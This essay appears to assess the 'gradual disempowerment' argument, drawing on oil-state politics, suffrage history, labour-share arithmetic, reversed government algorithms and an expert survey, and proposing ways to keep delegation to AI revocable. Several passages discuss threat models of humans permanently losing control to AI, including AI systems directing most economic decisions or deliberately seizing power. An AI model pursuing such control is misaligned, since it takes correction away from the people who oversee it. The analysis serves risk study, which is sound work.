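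Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

From 1940 to 1980, undemocratic countries became democracies at almost the same rate whether or not they had oil. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross also found this change when they compared each country with itself over time. They added that Haber and Menaldo should not have judged the 53 countries only against their own past. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much faster.

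The size of the effect is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimated how a rise of US$2,618 per person in yearly oil income, a typical difference in their data, would affect a country's democracy score on a scale from 0 to 100. The score would fall by 1 point over five years assuming the new pattern began in 1980, but by 4.7 points assuming it began in 1984. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect.

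Oil therefore probably helped some dictatorships survive after about 1980, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil had no effect, on average, on existing democracies. If AI income works like oil income, it is more likely to keep a dictator in power than to end democracy in Europe or North America.

The history of oil also suggests that it matters who gets the money. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies, like the old oil companies, can often avoid tax by recording their profits in another country. A government that lost its taxes on wages and could not tax AI profits would be poorer, but no less dependent on its people.

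The comparison with oil may understate the danger in one respect. Oil revenue can replace taxpayers, but a ruler who has it still needs soldiers, police and clerks, while AI might replace all of them.

### Norway and Botswana

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that the country puts its oil profits into a national fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Ross saw no discernible harm to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

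Ross's model suggests that oil harms democracy less in richer countries. In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, an oil field that added US$10 billion a year to exports would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income was US$800, but by only 0.16 points if it was US$8,000.

Wealth is not the only protection. Botswana was very poor at independence in 1966 but has held regular multi-party elections ever since. By the 1990s its mineral exports were worth 35% of GDP, the highest share in Ross's list. *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing* (Ploeg, 2011) names Botswana and Norway as countries that have benefited from their resources.

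Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can receive a great deal of money from outside its ordinary tax base and still serve its people. But the Norwegian state also needs its people, since most adults work and pay high taxes and the army conscripts both men and women. Its example therefore does not show how a state would treat citizens it did not need.

### How people won the vote

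If states answer to citizens because they need them, citizens should have gained rights when states needed them most. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men to fight wars. In 1918, near the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to all adult men and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after campaigners argued that people old enough to fight in Vietnam were old enough to vote.

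The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasise the threat of revolt. In their account, an elite that fears revolt can promise to share its wealth, but people know it may break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can still vote after the protests end. Industrialisation may have increased the threat. Bullock and colleagues cite research by Sam van Noort, who argues that factory workers are more likely to organise mass protests and that these protests are harder to suppress.

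Other cases fit this explanation less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although they neither served in the army nor threatened revolution. In Switzerland, only men could vote on the question, and they approved votes for women in national elections in 1971. Historians also attribute some reforms to competition between parties, each hoping to win the new voters' support.

A government can also depend heavily on people and still oppress them. Black Americans fought in both world wars and paid taxes, but most of those in the South could not vote until the 1960s. The Soviet Union depended on millions of workers and soldiers whom it terrorised. Mass schooling, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as a result of the state's dependence on its people, did not always benefit them either. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that governments often expanded schools after internal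 conflicts to teach obedience.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He thinks people's power comes mainly from what they could do if pushed too far, such as strike, rebel or stop working. His account fits the history better because it explains why terrible governments could last for decades and why most still had to keep their people fed. It also means that a state's need for its people guarantees them much less than a say in government.

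### Pensioners and property

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to premise 1. Most of them no longer work, and no army would recruit them, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. No democracy has taken the vote away from the old, though a visiting professor in San Diego, annoyed by conservative retirees, proposed it in 1970 (Van Parijs, *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice*).

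The end of conscription is further evidence that rights can outlast the need that helped create them. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers.

Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that these groups lived among people whom the state still needed. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abolished pensions would anger its workforce. If the state needed nobody's work, pensioners would lose this protection. The reply is plausible, but it cannot be checked against any real country, and it leaves out habit and moral belief. Many officials would refuse to cancel an election because they think it wrong, however little voters contribute to the budget.

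Property could give people power even if they had no jobs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that income would go to the owners of AI systems and other capital, who would be human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution would make citizens dependent on the state. The government now needs people's taxes. If people lived on government payments instead, it could threaten to stop paying them, and they would have no taxes to withhold in return. Kulveit and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that owning property did not keep England's landed aristocracy in power during the industrial revolution. They started out rich but lost influence to entrepreneurs whose wealth grew faster.

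Ownership is also very unequal. An essay from RadicalxChange's *Between Abundance and Scarcity* describes legal rights as a partition between equal votes and unequal wealth. Rich people want to buy political power, and poor people want to use their votes to get a larger share of the wealth. If most people lost their wages while a few owned the machines, both groups would have more reason to break through the partition.

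A government could reduce that pressure by giving every citizen shares in AI companies while workers still had the power to demand them. Shareholders would then have an income that did not depend on a minister's approval each year. They would still need courts and police to stop a later government from taking the shares back.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states might neglect citizens whose work had no value, but argues that power would then pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials rather than away from humanity altogether. This is a good objection to the argument as a whole. Premises 1 and 2 can explain why most people might lose their influence, but not why a president or the head of an AI company would. For that, Kulveit and colleagues have to rely on the claim in premise 3 that competition would drive these people to give up control.

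### A state too strong or too weak

A state that needs its people can serve them only if it is also able to act. Bullock and colleagues borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. A society stays in the corridor only while the state and its citizens both grow stronger and keep each other in check.

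AI could shift power toward the state or away from it. Software that monitored every street camera and payment would strengthen the state, but people could also use AI to set up complicated finances, communicate in secret or invent false identities. Digital technology has already had both effects. Electronic payments have made illegal trade harder in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies have made money laundering easier.

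AI might also help citizens hold a government to account. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. In the rural hospital example, each resident's AI could find the report on ambulance journeys and write an objection. Few residents could afford a lawyer to do that today. Kulveit and colleagues also propose such AI delegates as one remedy.

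But better advice does not give people more bargaining power. A resident may learn why the closure is wrong and still be unable to stop it if the minister does not need anyone's support. The government would probably have more computing power than any resident, and the company supplying the residents' AI could limit what it did. These tools would be most useful where elections and courts still worked, because a well-argued objection can change the result there.

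Being able to hide from a state does not give people control over it. If AI helped millions of people avoid tax, the government would be weaker but no more responsive to them, and it might close hospitals because it had run out of money.

Bullock and colleagues want governments to use AI to strengthen both sides, for example by letting millions of people take part in consultations and by protecting private data. They don't estimate which direction is more likely, and the answer may differ between countries. Facial recognition seems to have reduced protest in China, where the police were already powerful. If a government struggles to collect taxes, AI may help its opponents more than it helps the government.

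### If people keep some of the work

Premise 2 would be false if people remained essential to the economy and the state. Irwin and colleagues say that mass unemployment is not inevitable and that AI replaces all human labour only in the most extreme forecasts. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats what machines can do and whether human labour keeps an economic role as separate questions. People may prefer a human nurse or judge even if a machine could do the job.

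Wages could also rise as automation spreads. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised economies is higher than the level that would maximise wages. On that estimate, technology that reduced that share would make workers better off.

The dependence argument can hold despite both points, because a government may need people less even while they earn more. For example, if output triples while labour's share of it halves, total labour income still rises by 50%.

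| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 30% |
| Wages | 60 | 90 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 210 |

Wages rise by half, but they fall from three-fifths of the income that the government can tax to less than a third. A formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, which Irwin and colleagues reproduce, shows what this does to revenue. If *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise, the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP, is

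*s* / (1 + *εs*)

If *ε* is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, a fall in labour's share from 60% to 30% lowers the maximum from 37.5% of GDP to about 23%. If labour's share fell to 5%, the maximum would be just under 5%.

If labour's share fell to 23% of GDP, workers would still be far too important for a government to ignore. A partial loss of work would therefore reduce their influence but not eliminate it. The argument that governments could disregard workers entirely depends on something close to the extreme forecasts. Nobody knows how small labour's share would have to be before a government could safely do so.

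Governments may stop needing people in some roles before others. Even a large army employs only a small part of the population, so a state could automate its forces while most citizens still had jobs. Those citizens could still go on strike, but the government would no longer have to worry that its soldiers might refuse to fire on them.

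## Whether the loss of control could become permanent

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for a good future. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors could eventually rebuild. By the same definition, losing control of government would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never regain it.

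### Comfortable lives without control

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent human disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. They note that this could happen to a prosperous population. Delegating decisions is not enough to cause it, because people who can cancel the arrangement still have influence.

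Kulveit and colleagues would count such a future as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own goals. They also could not correct mistakes, including moral ones. If a European empire had permanently handed its decisions to machines that followed the laws of 1800, slavery might still be legal there, even though its subjects might be much richer by now.

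Some people reject this value judgement. Hardly anyone today influences the course of civilisation, and most lives go well or badly for other reasons, such as health and family. Someone who thinks only well-being matters would prefer a contented population without power to a miserable one that governed itself.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just humans. If AI systems could have good lives of their own, a future under their control might fulfil that potential. Bales leaves open whether some kinds of disempowerment would be desirable, since a cruel dictator losing control is different from a democracy losing it.

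There is less disagreement about the long term. Even someone who values self-government only as a means to good lives would want some assurance that the machines would keep providing those lives, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for centuries.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans as a species lose their influence over society. By that definition, a permanent dictatorship by a few people using AI would be a different catastrophe, because those few humans would still be in control.

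### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues separate two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

A hypothetical economy produces 100 units a year, and people decide how to spend all of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, but people decide how to spend only 200, and AI systems direct the rest. People have twice as much to spend as before but control only a fifth of the economy. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if the AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people's 200 units buy less food and heating than their 100 once did.

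In government, relative disempowerment could look like ordinary democracy. Elections would still take place, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat human involvement as a source of error or a security risk and remove it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a relative loss of control with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. That loss has lasted for generations, but it has not been total or final. In 2020, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Native American reservation.

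Relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. It could also lead to absolute disempowerment, because people with little influence may be unable to stop their position from getting worse.

### The pressure to hand over decisions

Premise 3 of the existential argument is that competition and cost push governments to hand decisions to machines. Kulveit and colleagues add a third pressure, rulers' wish for control.

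Rivalry between states matters even in peacetime. If two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 6% a year through heavy automation while the other grows at 3%, the first economy will be twice the size of the second after 24 years. The first country can then afford a much larger army. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful countries could eventually be those whose people have the least influence.

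Inefficient states can survive for a long time. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, and North Korea's government has lasted through decades of poverty. Rivalry between states also affects some parts of government much more than others. An army that reacts slowly may lose a war, but a slow pension office doesn't give other countries a reason to invade.

Automation saves the most money on routine work. If an official's decision costs $40 and a program's costs $1, an agency that makes a million decisions a year saves $39 million by automating them. Automating the top of government would save little, because a cabinet of 20 ministers costs almost nothing compared with the civil service.

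Rulers who want control have a reason to replace their officials, but not themselves, with obedient software, which does not build a following, take bribes or refuse orders out of conscience.

The case for premise 3 is therefore strong for administration and weakest for the highest decisions, which matter most to the existential argument. Automation at lower levels could strengthen the case somewhat for those decisions. A president who has replaced the civil service with software has nobody else to ask for a second opinion, and could fall into the Chancellor Trap without ever deciding to give up control.

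### How safeguards could fail together

Premise 4 is that existing safeguards would not correct the drift. This may seem unlikely, because the economy, culture and the state normally restrain one another. Voters can make a government regulate companies, for example, and newspapers can expose ministers.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this influence can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to lobby governments and shape attitudes to smoking. AI companies could use theirs to weaken the rules on AI, which would increase their profits and give them more money for lobbying.

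Using one system to repair another can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government protects people from manipulative AI content by deciding what they may see, it gains power over what they think of the government. If it instead gives voters more direct power, whoever shapes their opinions gains more influence over the state.

The same temptations also affect all three systems at once. Companies want cheaper workers, governments want faster administration, and many people want a companion who never loses patience. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that any one system would keep working well enough to correct the others.

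Their tobacco example ends more hopefully than they suggest. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% did in 2022. Doctors published evidence of the harm, states sued the companies, and governments raised taxes and banned smoking in many public places. This took decades, and millions of people died in the meantime. It also helped that the doctors and lawyers could do their work without the tobacco companies. Officials who needed an AI company's model to investigate that company would be in a weaker position.

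*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives another reason why safeguards might fail. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information for how well it attracts attention worsen this tendency. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work. For example, a flood-planning unit of 100 people that lost a tenth of its remaining staff to emergencies every year would have 35 left after ten years.

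Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so agencies leave more decisions to AI and become even less able to make them. The machines keep applying the values their developers built in. A system designed in 2026 could still be enforcing the values of 2026 in 2050, even if people's values had changed by then, because no institution had the expertise to change the system.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Remedies such as a formal process for contesting decisions only delay this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo built the model on the assumption that the processes reinforce one another, so these figures illustrate the argument but are not forecasts.

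Governments have sometimes protected long-term work from short-term pressure. Norway kept saving its oil income through several crises, and many legislatures let independent central banks set interest rates so that ministers cannot cut rates just before an election.

### Jedlička's objection

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, each loss of influence leads to another, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He calls this technological determinism because it treats technology as driving events and people as onlookers. He finds it implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

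A belief can change events even if it is false. A sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI was about to take everyone's work could lead to strikes, new political movements and restrictive laws before AI had taken many jobs. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that is caused by the expectation of advanced AI and is large enough to change how AI develops. If expectations can have this effect, predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

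Technological change has often provoked revolt. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on the use of AI in their work. Jedlička thinks the skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stricter laws on AI and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use the technology. If AI spreads through these systems at different speeds, it is unlikely to disempower everyone at once. A country that kept control could also show others how to do it.

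This is a serious objection to premise 4. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to argue that it would fail because an automated security force could predict unrest and stop it. That argument applies only once a government has such a force, and people could resist while the government was still building it.

Resistance does not always succeed, though. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept their machines. Nuclear power supports Jedlička's argument better. Public opposition helped to persuade Germany to close its last reactors in 2023, although they still produced useful electricity. But German opposition did not stop other countries, such as China, from building reactors.

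Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the rulers it was meant to remove, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt began. He also warns that humanity's record of correcting its mistakes may reflect luck. His critique gives reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but less reason to think that a revolt would succeed, especially if it came late, when the government no longer needed people's work.

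### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that people would lose control even gradually. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but organisations take much longer to turn them into products and reorganise work around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines.

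Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI system may be able to do a job well, but people decide what it can access and what it may do without permission. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

In their view, competition often rewards companies that keep their systems under control, because customers and regulators punish those whose systems are unsafe. In 2023, for instance, California suspended the taxi company Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while its rival Waymo continued to expand.

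Governments face less of this discipline because people affected by Robodebt, for example, could not take their welfare claims to a competitor. Some governments also hope to move much faster than factory owners did. The United Arab Emirates' two-year programme will be a useful test of the essay's claims about adoption. Rapid advances in AI since 2025 are a weaker test, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's capabilities to grow faster than its use.

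Slow adoption would give courts, voters and legislators time to react, but it would not guarantee a different result. Factories were slow to give up steam power, but they eventually did. If governments took forty years to automate, nearly everyone who remembered how to do the work would have retired by the end.

### Decisions that governments took back

Governments have already reversed some automated decisions, occasionally within days. England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of Covid, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered nearly 40% of the proposed A-level grades, which universities use to select students. Pupils received their results on 13 August and protested in the streets. On 17 August the government let them have their teachers' grades instead.

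In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined data from several Dutch agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation had sued. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system selected people. The government did not appeal, but parliament later passed a broader law on sharing data to fight crime and fraud.

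Both reversals were fairly easy because people could take over from the software. Teachers in England had already submitted grades, so Ofqual did not have to organise new assessments. Dutch agencies still had investigators who could look for fraud without SyRI. When Australia conceded that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, it too still had officials who could ask for payslips.

A state that had dismissed such staff would find this much harder. If a court struck down the software that decided every benefit claim, ministers might have to choose between breaking the law and paying nobody. Judges who foresaw this might let the software run for years while the government looked for a replacement.

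The English and Dutch governments also feared voters or obeyed courts. Their reversals are good evidence that a democracy can undo automation at an early stage, but not much evidence about a state that has lost both its staff and its reasons to respond to the public.

### What could make the loss permanent

People who stop doing a task can quickly become worse at it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced the tool and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

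Lost skills would delay a recovery but would not necessarily prevent it. Suppose an agency that once had 1,000 caseworkers has 50 left, and each can train two new ones every three years. If the recruits then train others at the same rate, the agency will have 150 caseworkers after three years, 450 after six and 1,350 after nine. AI could speed this up by teaching the recruits, if whoever controlled it allowed that.

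Dependence on AI could be a bigger obstacle to regaining control. If AI agents ran payments, hospitals and the electricity supply, switching them all off at once might kill more people than leaving them on. People could replace the agents one at a time, unless they relied on one another so closely that none would work alone.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that AI systems could write laws that suit machines and that people cannot understand. A legislature could still repeal such a law, but it would not know what effects the repeal would have. Most taxpayers cannot follow the tax code today, but they can hire an accountant who understands it. If only machines could follow the law, the accountant would also need an AI system to explain it, and could check the explanation only by asking another AI system.

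The hardest obstacle to remove may be rulers who have no reason to hand power back. Rulers have often given up power because they faced a revolt, ran out of money or could no longer rely on their soldiers. A government that got both its income and its soldiers from machines would be like an extreme rentier state, with little to fear from its people. A dictator's death can also give opponents a chance, but an AI system that enforced a fixed set of rules would not die.

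Even so, the loss would be permanent only if people's yearly chance of regaining control fell almost to zero and stayed there. If that chance were 1%, they would have about a 37% chance of failing for a century, but less than a 1% chance of failing for 500 years. The yearly chance would also have to stay near zero in every country, because people in a country that was still free could help the others.

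No regime has ever made people's loss of control permanent, but every regime so far has needed people, so we cannot settle the question from history. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step, so proof that people had become dependent on AI would not prove that they could never regain control. Bales reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that deliberately seize power. The most radical forms of human disempowerment would require those systems to become extremely powerful, and the case for expecting that is speculative.

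### Combining the five premises

The existential argument works only if all five of its premises are true, so its overall probability can be low even if each premise is plausible. If each has an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%.

| Assumption | Chance that all five premises are true |
|---|---|
| Each premise 50% likely, independent | 3% |
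| Each premise 80% likely, independent | 33% |
| First four premises 90% likely, permanence 5%, independent | 3% |
| Each premise 50% likely, but all depend on how capable AI becomes | 16% |

The premises are not independent, as the last row illustrates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all human work. If it does, each premise is 80% likely, and if it does not, each is 20% likely. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is 0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or about 16%. That is about five times the figure for independent premises.

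Dependence between the premises can also lower the result. If Jedlička is right that rapid automation provokes resistance, the events that make premise 3 true could help make premise 4 false.

Nobody has the data to calculate these probabilities, so the arithmetic is more useful for finding which premise people disagree about. Two people could both reach 3%, one because they doubt every premise equally and the other because they accept the first four and doubt only that the loss would be permanent. The result also leaves out other routes to a permanent loss of control, such as a coup by people with powerful AI.

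### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

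One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Experts assessed severity only for the risks they knew about, and 127 said they had expertise in this one.

The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than US$100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks, including loss of human agency, more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. For the related risk that AI would concentrate power in a few hands, the average estimate was 11% with such precautions and 18% without them.

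One expert estimated a 5% chance that loss of human agency would lead to catastrophe with precautions and a 10% chance without them, explaining that cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another thought the next five years might offer the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes, because people could later become so dependent on millions of AI agents that they couldn't turn them off.

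The survey did not estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control. The world could recover from losing US$100 billion, and gradual disempowerment could take much longer than five years. The experts may also have been unusually worried, since some volunteered for the study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. They also cite forecasting tournaments whose participants put the chance of a much larger catastrophe by 2030, with 800 million deaths, at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

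Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results identify risks worth attention now, not events that will definitely happen.

### Keeping delegation revocable

England could drop its exam algorithm within days because it had a human alternative ready. A benefits agency with 10,000 cases a month could keep a human alternative by having officials decide a random 1,000 without software. The officials would stay in practice, and the agency could compare their decisions with the software's. If a court suspended the software, these officials might double their output for a few months and handle the most urgent fifth of cases while the agency hired more people.

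The agency would need to test whether it could manage without the software. It could run one office without it for a week each year and record how many people received the right payment on time. An ordinary audit would not show this, because it checks only whether the software makes correct decisions.

A legislature could also make each delegation expire after three years unless it voted for renewal. Supporters of an automated system would then have to win a vote to keep it, and critics would no longer have to win a vote or a lawsuit to end it. But legislators would have little choice if the agency had no other way to do the work.

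Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term institutions, which only a supermajority could change, and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions themselves. Sahoo accepts that this would be slow and wasteful, but argues that people lose the ability to deliberate without practice. The requirement could still become a formality, as human review often does when officials have too little time.

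Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking whether people are losing control by tracking AI's share of the economy, its role in courts and lawmaking, the complexity of legislation, and how far democratic processes still affect what governments do. Some of these are poor measures of control. Laws, for example, can become more complicated because the economy does, and a government could simplify their wording without giving anyone more influence. A better measure might be how long a newly elected government takes to change an automated policy, and how closely the result matches the government's instructions.

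The pressures behind premise 3 would work against all these measures. Reserve staff look idle, so a finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cut them first. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and because a country that acts alone may fall behind. Falling behind is a much smaller problem for a benefits office, which has no foreign rival, than for an army, so a government could start with benefits offices without waiting for an international agreement.
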